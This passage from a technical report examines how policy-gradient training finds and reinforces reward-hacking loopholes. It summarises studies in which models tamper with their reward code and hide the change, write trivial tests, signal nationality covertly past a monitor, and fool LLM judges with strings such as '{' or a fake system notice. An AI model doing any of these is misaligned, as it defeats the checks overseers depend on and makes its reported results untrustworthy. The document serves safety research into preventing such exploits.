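Davis and Recht show that an idealised GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, while plain policy gradients maximise p, the probability of passing. Both functions increase with p, so a sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum under either, which is to always pass. They see no reason in general to prefer one function over another and compare the choice to picking a loss function for a classifier, though they allow that it could affect how optimisation proceeds.

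Policy gradients can stall when rewarded behaviour is rare, as an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues shows. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet with ordinary cross-entropy and with REINFORCE, which used the same labels only to grade sampled guesses, giving a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts. Cross-entropy training improved steadily, but REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image.

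### What a group of rollouts contains

The calculations so far use exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. If a model produces a rare answer with probability 0.001, a group of eight rollouts contains it with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The answer takes about 125 groups on average to appear, and there is still a 37% chance that it hasn't appeared by then. Two otherwise identical training runs can therefore find the same behaviour at quite different times. For an answer with probability one in a million, the average wait is about 125,000 groups.

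The chance of sampling a rare answer at first grows in proportion to the number of rollouts per prompt. With 64 rollouts, the chance of seeing an answer with probability 0.001 is 6.2%. A loophole that works across a whole training set will earn its first reward much sooner than one that works on a single problem, because more rollouts can find it. If each rollout has a 0.001 chance of using the loophole to pass, a training step with 256 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt produces about two examples.

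When the rare answer is the only success in a group of eight, GRPO makes the most of it. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of

(7/8) / √(7/64) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each failure has one of about −0.38. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, and then the success gets 2.47. In the two-answer problem with a learning rate of 0.1, one such group raises p from 0.001 to about 0.00107. Doubling p takes about ten lucky groups.

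The limited number of samples also weakens the special weights described above. In theory, GRPO multiplies the gradient of a prompt with p = 0.001 by 32. With eight rollouts, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives an average multiplier of only about 2.6, because nearly all the groups contain no success. For very small p, the multiplier is √(N − 1), where N is the group size.

Tajwar and colleagues' own method, MaxRL, divides the summed gradient of the successes by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. They explain what this does with the series

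log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. Plain policy gradients follow the first term, and MaxRL with N rollouts follows the first N terms on average. Its weight is therefore (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. With eight rollouts and p = 0.001 this is about 8, against 1,000 for true maximum likelihood. On ImageNet, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training once it had enough rollouts. Reweighting helps a great deal once successes appear in the sample, but no weight can amplify a success that the model did not produce.

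### When learning stops

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the group produces no policy gradient, even if an answer that wasn't sampled would score much higher. This is true whether all eight rollouts fail, pass or get a partial mark of 0.6.

This halt can be temporary, since the next group may contain a different reward. A softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, so in principle a better answer will eventually appear, but the training budget may run out first. Davis and Recht state that, in practice, no version of the policy gradient can make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

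Groups in which every rollout passes matter most for loopholes, because a passing loophole earns the same reward as a passing honest solution. If the model always solves a problem honestly, the loophole offers no extra reward, so training does not push the policy towards it. If the model already uses the loophole on every attempt, training does not push the policy away from it either.

On harder problems, a loophole can earn more reward on average than honest attempts because it passes more reliably. Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 60% of the time and its loophole passes 99% of the time, and let p be the probability that it tries the loophole. Its expected reward is 0.99p + 0.6(1 − p), so the loophole's advantage is 0.39. If the two pass rates stay fixed, the two-answer formula gives about 1,300 units of time for p to grow from 0.001 to one half, or about 139 from 0.01. If honest attempts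 pass only 5% of the time, the advantage is 0.94, and the time from 0.001 falls to about 540.

This is compatible with the KL-regularised optimum, which preserves the ratio of passing honest solutions to passing loopholes. With a weak penalty, reaching that optimum would require almost perfect reliability at honest work. A model that cannot tell in advance which of its honest attempts will fail can't achieve this, but it can earn more reward by shifting towards the loophole. If honest skill rises to 99% before the loophole becomes common, the loophole's lead disappears. If the problem is beyond the model's ability, the lead remains for as long as training continues.

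### Convergence theorems and their conditions

The best-known positive result is for tabular policies, which store a separate logit for every action in every state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on these logits brings the policy's value to the optimum from every state as the number of steps goes to infinity, even though expected reward is not a concave function of the logits and gradient ascent can get stuck on such functions. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact, the learning rate is small enough and training starts in every state with positive probability. The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

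The condition on starting states is there because the gradient for a state's logits is proportional to how often the policy visits that state. Mei and colleagues give a simple example in which the condition fails: the states are isolated from each other and training never starts in one of them, so the policy there never improves. They leave open whether the condition is necessary when the states are connected.

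Mei and colleagues also showed that after t steps, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If all K actions start equally likely, the gap is at most 5K²/t. They used an example with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, to show that the dependence on c cannot be removed. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps just to leave the neighbourhood of the second-best action.

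The gradient formula explains the difference. In the second case, the logit of the 0.9 action at first rises more than four times as fast as the logit of the best action, because the 0.9 action is five times as common. Once the 0.9 action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action's reward is only about 0.1 above average and its logit rises slowly. In the same way, a perfect loophole may stay rare for a long time if the policy already favours an honest strategy that works fairly well. This can also happen to a perfect honest strategy if the policy favours a mediocre loophole.

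Long-run rates can hide this kind of delay. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculate the exact remaining error for tabular softmax policies as t grows. For the two-answer problem, their formula gives an error of 1/(2t) whatever the starting probability. This is correct in the limit, but a run that starts from a probability of one in a million spends its first 500,000 units of time on the plateau before the limit becomes informative. Their main result is a proof that tabular policies still converge to the optimum even though common software samples states without the discounting that the theory calls for, and so follows a slightly wrong gradient.

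How bad can the delay get? Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct environments in which the number of steps is at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

Here |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Policy gradient needs this many updates just to bring the average gap down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. The conditions look favourable, since the gradients are exact, each state has at most three actions, and the start is uniform over both states and actions.

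The construction is a chain of key states in which each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The difficulty comes from delayed rewards over long sequences of actions, and the theorem needs γ above 0.96 and a very large number of states. Li and colleagues designed the construction as a worst case, so it does not estimate how long a typical task takes, but it rules out a general guarantee that policy gradients reach the optimum in a reasonable time, even when sampling is not a problem.

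### Small reward differences in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a result that applies directly to language models and to graded rewards as well as pass/fail ones. For a single prompt and rewards between −1 and 1,

|gradient of expected reward| ≤ 6 L G σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens, G measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs. If nearly all the outputs earn about the same reward, σ is small and so is the gradient, even if that reward is poor. For a pass/fail reward the bound is loose. At a success rate of 0.001, σ^(2/3) is about 0.1, whereas the identity above already gives a factor of 0.001.

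They also compared training times in a simplified setting with linear models and inputs that do not interfere with each other. Reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/σ², while supervised learning needs at most order ln(1/σ). With pass/fail rewards and a small p, σ² is proportional to p, so these bounds scale as 1/p and ln(1/p), as in the two-answer problem.

Razin and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the pretrained model's reward was low and barely varied on many prompts. On two of these three, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, reinforcement learning tended to change reward more on prompts with a higher initial σ. The correlation between a prompt's initial σ and the change in its reward was 0.48 and 0.46, compared with only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning.

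Poor sampling alone could produce a correlation like this, so they ran a second set of experiments with few enough labels to calculate the gradient exactly, without sampling. They trained classifiers to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then fine-tuned them towards a single label. For some examples, the classifier had learned to give that label a low probability. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning quickly reached the maximum. This is good evidence that the small gradient causes delay by itself, even without the problem of never sampling the right answer.

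In one set of language-model experiments, a short period of supervised fine-tuning improved the training reward, while higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses did not. On NarrativeQA, supervised fine-tuning with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. A few demonstrations made high-reward outputs probable enough for the policy gradient to increase their probability further. Demonstrations that contained a loophole could have the same effect on outputs that exploit it.

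### Entropy bonuses and natural gradients

An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more outputs. In the two-answer problem this multiplies the growth rate of p by

1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p)

With τ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7 at p = 0.001 and 2.4 at p = 0.000001. The factor of p² remains, so the bonus shortens the plateau only modestly.

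The entropy bonus is more useful later in training. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients it makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of steps t, instead of in proportion to 1/t. However, the policy converges to a different target, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(r/τ). If one of a million possible answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, then with τ = 0.1 the rewarded answer has a probability of only about 2% at the optimum. Mei and colleagues also point out that an entropy bonus does not solve exploration satisfactorily, because it does not depend on which actions the policy is uncertain about.

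The natural policy gradient makes a bigger difference. It rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For tabular softmax policies, according to Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, the result is to add a multiple of each action's advantage directly to its logit. The action's own probability no longer appears in the update. In the two-answer problem the gap then grows at a constant rate of 1, and

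dp/dt = p(1 − p)

A behaviour with starting probability p₀ takes ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) units of time to reach a probability of one half, which is 6.9 units from 0.001 and 13.8 from one in a million. This is close to supervised learning. Agarwal and colleagues prove that coming within ε of the optimum takes at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states and actions.

These results assume that the advantage of every action is known exactly, including actions that the policy almost never takes. A language model has to estimate advantages from its own rollouts, and it can't estimate the advantage of an answer until it has produced that answer. If the answer has probability 0.001, that takes about 1,000 attempts. Li and colleagues describe PPO as built on the natural gradient and suggest that this helps explain its success. But PPO still learns from sampled rollouts, so although it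 can respond more strongly to a rare success, it doesn't produce the first one any sooner.

### From tables to large networks

The identity between the policy gradient and supervised learning on successes holds for any differentiable policy, but the convergence theorems do not carry over in the same way. A large network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and may have local optima that a table of logits does not. For general policies, Wang, Zhou and colleagues show only that the gradient becomes small at some points in training, which can happen even when the policy is poor. The condition that training starts in every state is also unrealistic for a language model, whose states are all the texts it might have written so far.

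The tabular estimates of training time may be too long or too short because a network shares its parameters across prompts. A behaviour that is rare on a hard problem can become common after the model learns it on easier ones, which would make the estimates too long for loopholes as well as for intended skills. Sharing can also make rare behaviour rarer if updates that strengthen common answers weaken the alternatives. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam do not remove the problem. Razin and colleagues note that these optimisers rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

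Tajwar and colleagues report results suggesting that language models do lose rare successes during training. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on school-level mathematics problems for up to 50 passes through the data, using GRPO and a related policy-gradient method, RLOO. Both methods improved the model's average accuracy but greatly reduced its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 1. A success rate near 0 brings back the plateau, because the model rarely samples the answers that would raise it.

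MaxRL kept more of these rare successes. In experiments with models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, it produced at least one correct solution on a larger share of the training problems than GRPO did. The experiments did not test what happens when the grader accepts a loophole, but MaxRL's weighting depends only on the reward. If a loophole accounts for most of the few passes on a problem, a method that amplifies rare successes would amplify the loophole too.

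## How does credit assignment over many steps affect loopholes?

Exploiting a loophole often takes several actions. A coding agent might have to find the test files, work out how the tests run, edit one of the tests and then submit its program. If the only reward comes at the end, it does not show which of those actions earned it. Credit assignment is the problem of working this out, and how well a training method solves it affects how fast each step of the exploit becomes more common.

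### One score for thousands of actions

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives typical rollout lengths. A solution to a school-level mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 competition, and agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and then acts sensibly for dozens of turns, the sensible actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

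Ideally, each action would have its own advantage:

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t A_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

Here s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action. A_t is the reward the policy can expect after taking a_t, minus the reward it can expect on average from s_t. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that a final reward does not supply A_t. One way to measure an action's effect is to restore the exact situation, try the action and an alternative many times each, and compare the average rewards.

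Logs of past rollouts may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action and every rollout earns a reward of 1. The logs are equally consistent with the action helping or hurting, because they never show what the other action would have earned after the same toss.

### Why noise grows with length

Giving the whole rollout's score to every action makes the gradient estimate noisier as rollouts get longer. Suppose a rollout contains 100 yes-or-no choices, the policy makes each one at random, and only one affects whether the rollout passes. With a baseline of 0.5, each rollout pushes all 100 choices by the same amount. The push on the choice that matters is always in the right direction, so eight rollouts move it 8 units. The pushes on each of the other 99 choices have random directions, so they add up to only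 about √8, or 2.8 units. But the combined random movement across all 99 has length √(8 × 99), or about 28 units, more than three times the useful movement.

The variance of the random part grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant choices. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same roughly linear growth for one component of the variance, under simplifying assumptions. It also notes that long tasks can become harder because successes are rarer.

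The second difficulty, confirming that an early move was good, can be much worse. If a good opening move succeeds only when 50 later steps all go right, and each does so 90% of the time, only one rollout in about 190 confirms that the move was good. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) concludes that the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps for every method based on sampling alone.

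A critic like PPO's can avoid this growth if it is accurate enough. Each step's credit is then the change in the critic's prediction of the final reward. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when an agent fixes a bug, the fix gets +0.5 whatever happens later. Over a rollout, these changes add up to the final reward minus the first prediction, so an accurate critic divides credit among the steps without adding to the total. But accurate critics are hard to train. *GraphHCA* describes critics for large language models as resource-intensive and sometimes unstable.

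Supervised learning largely avoids the problem, because the loss on a demonstration is a sum with one term per token:

−Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

A 1,000-token demonstration gives the model 1,000 targets, whereas a pass/fail reward is a single score for the whole rollout. However, supervised learning also trains the model to copy steps that contributed nothing, and if the demonstration exploits a loophole, it directly teaches the model every step of the exploit.

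### Exploits that need several steps

Suppose an exploit needs four steps, and the policy takes each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The full sequence occurs in 0.05⁴ of rollouts, or about 6 in a million. With 2,048 rollouts per training step, the first example takes about 78 training steps to appear on average. Even with exact gradients, progress would be slow, because the other three steps rarely follow the first. Taking the first step therefore raises the expected reward by only 0.05³, or 1/8,000, of the final reward.

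Now suppose the first two steps earn a reward of 0.2 by themselves, and the full exploit still earns 1. The policy takes both steps in one rollout in 400, or about five times per training step, and the advantage of the first step is about 80 times as large as before. Once the policy takes both steps almost every time, the full exploit also occurs in about one rollout in 400.

Extending the earlier two-answer problem to four separate choices gives these times, with exact gradients:

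| Training signal | Time until every step has a probability of at least ½ |
|---|---|
| Supervised demonstration of all four steps | 2 |
| Policy gradient, with partial reward for the first two steps | about 800 |
| Policy gradient, with reward only for the full exploit | 23,000 |

Partial reward therefore lets training reach an exploit that blind sampling would almost never find. In practice, steps are seldom independent, and a model that has already learned the exploit may take all four steps together far more often than 6 times in a million.

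Long rollouts can also make exploits easier to find, because the agent can search for them within a single rollout. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a hidden way to see the solution. Three models used the hack, often only after several games, and after the first time they almost always used it again. The models were not trained between games. If such a run had earned a reward for its total score, training would have reinforced the search as well as the hack. *BenchShield* (2026) found a similar delay in agents' runs, where the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through, after legitimate work.

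### From flattery to reward tampering

Partial reward can also come from easier tasks. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In early tasks, the model could exploit the loophole by telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested the model on a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

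The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also altered tests in a way that would hide the change. A model that had only been trained to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, which suggests a rate below about 0.003%. Training the model not to exploit the early tasks reduced later tampering but did not eliminate it. The rates were low and the curriculum was artificial. But at 2,048 rollouts per step, a behaviour with a probability of 0.14% would earn its first reward within a step or two.

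Later work found broader effects. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, four open models learned about their testing environment from synthetic documents. Reinforcement learning on coding problems then led all four to hack, although the training prompt did not mention hacking.

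### Rewards for individual steps

Designers often respond to sparse rewards by adding the step scores described earlier. Unlike an accurate critic, these scores change the policy's total reward, so the policy can exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an example in agents that edit video. With a fixed weight on step rewards, the step score kept rising after the 30th update while the outcome score fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem while preserving the early guidance.

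Loopholes also depend on how designers combine step scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up the scores taught a model to produce steps that looked like thinking and to make fewer attempts at a solution. Its remedy is to value each step by the lowest score still to come, so extra high-scoring steps cannot make up for a bad one. *OpenReward* (2025) trained models to use tools while judging long answers, and rewarded a tool call only if the final judgement was correct. The models searched too much without that condition and too little when only the outcome was rewarded.

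Rewarding only the outcome has its own loopholes. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens with rewards concentrated on the last turn, and in one run the agents learned to declare the task complete too early. This exploit takes a single action, so sparse rewards did not make it harder for the agents to find.

### How incidental behaviour gets reinforced

When every action in a successful rollout gets the same credit, useless or dubious actions share in it. If a GRPO group of eight contains two passes, and one of the passing programs needlessly deletes a log file, the deletion gets an advantage of +1.73 along with everything else. Whether this makes deletion more common depends on what happens over many groups. For a behaviour b with its own logit, the gradient formula from the two-answer problem gives an average update, at a given point in a task, of

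P(b) × (E[R | b] − E[R]) = Cov(R, b)

where b counts as 1 if the policy does it and 0 otherwise. If deleting the file makes no difference to the reward, the covariance is zero, and the undeserved credit in some groups cancels the undeserved blame in others.

The cancellation holds only on average, and a finite run can drift either way. Finer credit assignment does not always reduce this drift. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that scoring separate steps could over-reward rare actions that happened to precede success, because few rollouts passed through the same situation. Giving less weight to estimates based on little evidence raised success rates by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points on two agent benchmarks.

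Shared parameters can also strengthen a dubious action when an update strengthens a useful one that the network represents similarly. A small real advantage can have a larger effect because it does not average out. Suppose a dubious step raises the pass rate by one percentage point and already occurs 10% of the time. In the two-answer problem, its probability reaches one half in about 660 units of time, which a long run can easily exceed.

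OpenAI's models seem to have picked up an odd habit of mentioning goblins this way. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable outputs that did not. Models trained on that reward through reinforcement learning learned to mention the creatures. OpenAI then used their outputs for supervised fine-tuning of new models, which spread the habit.

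### MONA: stopping credit from flowing backwards

If exploits depend on early steps that lead to reward later, one remedy is to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training updates each step using only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The approval score must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

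They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- **Test-driven development.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests covered validity and correctness, but not how much of the problem they covered.
- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the "correct" decisions always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.
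- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. It could earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing in both.

Ordinary reinforcement learning found the exploit in all three environments. After about 500 training steps in the first environment, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. In the loan environment, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not catch. At first this relied mostly on how an untrained model would read the summaries. This easier exploit later led to a harder one that worked better but required coordination between summary and decision.

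MONA avoided all these exploits, and in the two language-model environments it used the same rewards for each step as ordinary reinforcement learning. It earned less measured reward on programming, but its programs did better on held-out tests. Both methods sampled multi-step hacks during this training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning learned them. In Camera Dropbox, MONA also unlearned the exploit when training started from a policy that always used it. These results are good evidence that MONA works by changing which behaviour training reinforces, not just by making the exploits harder to find.

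A model's existing propensities can affect what it learns. In one loan run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality openly. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still conveyed nationality covertly. The researchers suggest it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, so it explored the covert route instead.

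They also describe an auction environment in which ordinary reinforcement learning did not settle on the exploit. Two agents could have earned more by agreeing who would win each auction at a very low price. They sometimes tried this and their rewards spiked, but they always returned to competitive bidding. Farquhar and colleagues think this was probably due to the learning setup, which had much longer episodes and updates from several agents. The result is inconclusive, but it fits the view that long sequences can prevent agents from learning a profitable exploit.

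### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts at first took for a blunder. MONA would probably have ruled it out because nobody would have approved it in advance. The method also does not stop exploits that fit within one step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch.

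Approval based on outcomes can bring reward hacking back. When Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring the result, the trained model again learned to convey nationality through its summaries.

Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), tested approval scores from learned classifiers. In the original released data, ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned approver also produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

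### Does better credit assignment raise the risk?

Better credit assignment helps training increase the proxy reward more efficiently. An accurate critic raises its prediction as soon as an agent reaches a situation from which an exploit usually succeeds, so the steps that set up the exploit get credit sooner. Like the natural gradient, a critic speeds up the reinforcement of exploits more than their discovery, since it can learn that a situation leads to an exploit's reward only from rollouts that include the exploit.

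Camera Dropbox provides the most direct evidence, because Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to solve the task and more likely to block the camera. This suggests that when the final reward is flawed, better credit assignment increases the risk of long exploits, even though it makes training less likely to reinforce irrelevant actions by accident. It also helps the model learn honest skills faster, but on tasks beyond the model's ability, where an exploit still earns more reward than honest attempts, it only makes the model learn the exploit sooner.

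## Which loopholes does policy-gradient training find in practice?

If policy gradients reinforce only what the policy samples, the first loophole to spread should be one that the policy already uses occasionally and the grader usually accepts. Researchers can measure both rates before training, so they can test this prediction.

### Propensity times acceptance

When no fixed rule can check an answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge to compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some judges have blind spots and may accept a lone "{", or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which of a judge's blind spots a policy exploits first under GRPO.

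Their predictor is exposure, the number of rewarded samples of a pattern that a training step should contain at the start of training:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

N is the number of rollouts per step, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. For example, if there are 256 rollouts per step, the policy produces a pattern 2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern's exposure is about 3.

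The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced such patterns by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 families of pattern. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, the exposure would have been below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns through a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had every dose once. Each judge's false-positive rates stayed the same across versions, which separates the effect of the policy's propensity to produce a pattern from the effect of the judge.

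The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four of the judges on hard and easy problems, nine tested the other three on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted patterns. The original model solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, used the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

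The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs are more convincing. Each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair of patterns so that exposure and one of the two rates alone would predict different winners, and they recorded their predictions before training. The pattern predicted by exposure won in all six runs. The table shows one run for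 each pair.

| Run | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.2% | 61% | 3.37 | step 50 |
| A | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.4% | 90% | 0.89 | step 70 |
| B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
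| C | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| C | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

The false-positive rate is still informative by itself. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure about 97% of the time. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

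### Hard problems and the 1.92 threshold

In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded samples per step. Of the 21 runs with planted patterns and hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above that level, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of those 13. It exploited nothing in the other eight. Lyu and colleagues found this threshold after the fact, as the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern, but the threshold set by the first four judges correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

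The number 1.92 may not carry over to other training runs. All the runs used 256 rollouts per step, so the threshold could equally be a share of about 0.75% of the batch. It may also depend on the length of the run. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step t at which exploitation began:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure)

By this formula, exploitation starts at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and at about step 280 for an exposure of 1, close to the end of a 300-step run. For an exposure of 0.03, the most the policy could have had without planted patterns, it starts at about step 10,000. That is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that the three runs without planted patterns were too short to show that the policy was safe, even though it exploited nothing in them.

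All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The reason is that the advantage measures an answer's reward relative to the average. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy problems, so a loophole that passes 61% of the time is no better than an ordinary attempt. They accepted only 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, where the same loophole is far above average. A score that multiplies propensity by the difference between the pattern's acceptance rate and the average rate, then adjusts for the spread of rewards, separated exploited patterns from the rest even better than exposure did. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, but the gap in acceptance rates remained within a single source.

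### Why a second loophole can take over

In run A of the table, the claim about theorems had an exposure of only 0.89, yet the policy was exploiting it by step 70. This happened because exposure describes the starting policy, and the average reward changes during training.

At first the judge accepted about 21% of the policy's answers. It accepted answers with either planted pattern much more often, so the more common pattern collected rewards faster. Once that pattern filled most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approached its own 61%, and it lost its advantage over the rest of the group. The judge accepted the second pattern, a claim about theorems, 90% of the time, so that pattern still had an advantage. By step 300 it had replaced the first. In a repeat of the run with a different random seed, the second pattern had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, and the first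 was not replaced.

In six of the runs, a later pattern joined or replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. So a training run can move from common loopholes to reliable ones if the policy keeps sampling the reliable ones for long enough.

Fixing one flaw at a time has limited value for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule rejected the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule rejected the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly identified the new pattern in one of these two runs. In the other, it selected the fake system notice, which the judge accepted only slightly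 more often than the average answer and which did not spread.

These results come from one small model, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The automatic detectors recognised only the 14 known families, so the study provides little evidence about unlisted exploits. The patterns were also planted artificially, and the evidence that more frequent planting increased exploitation was borderline (p = 0.056). The study is strong evidence that exposure ranks known, simple loopholes at the start of a run, but weaker evidence about how capable models develop a propensity for complicated ones.

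### When hacking takes over

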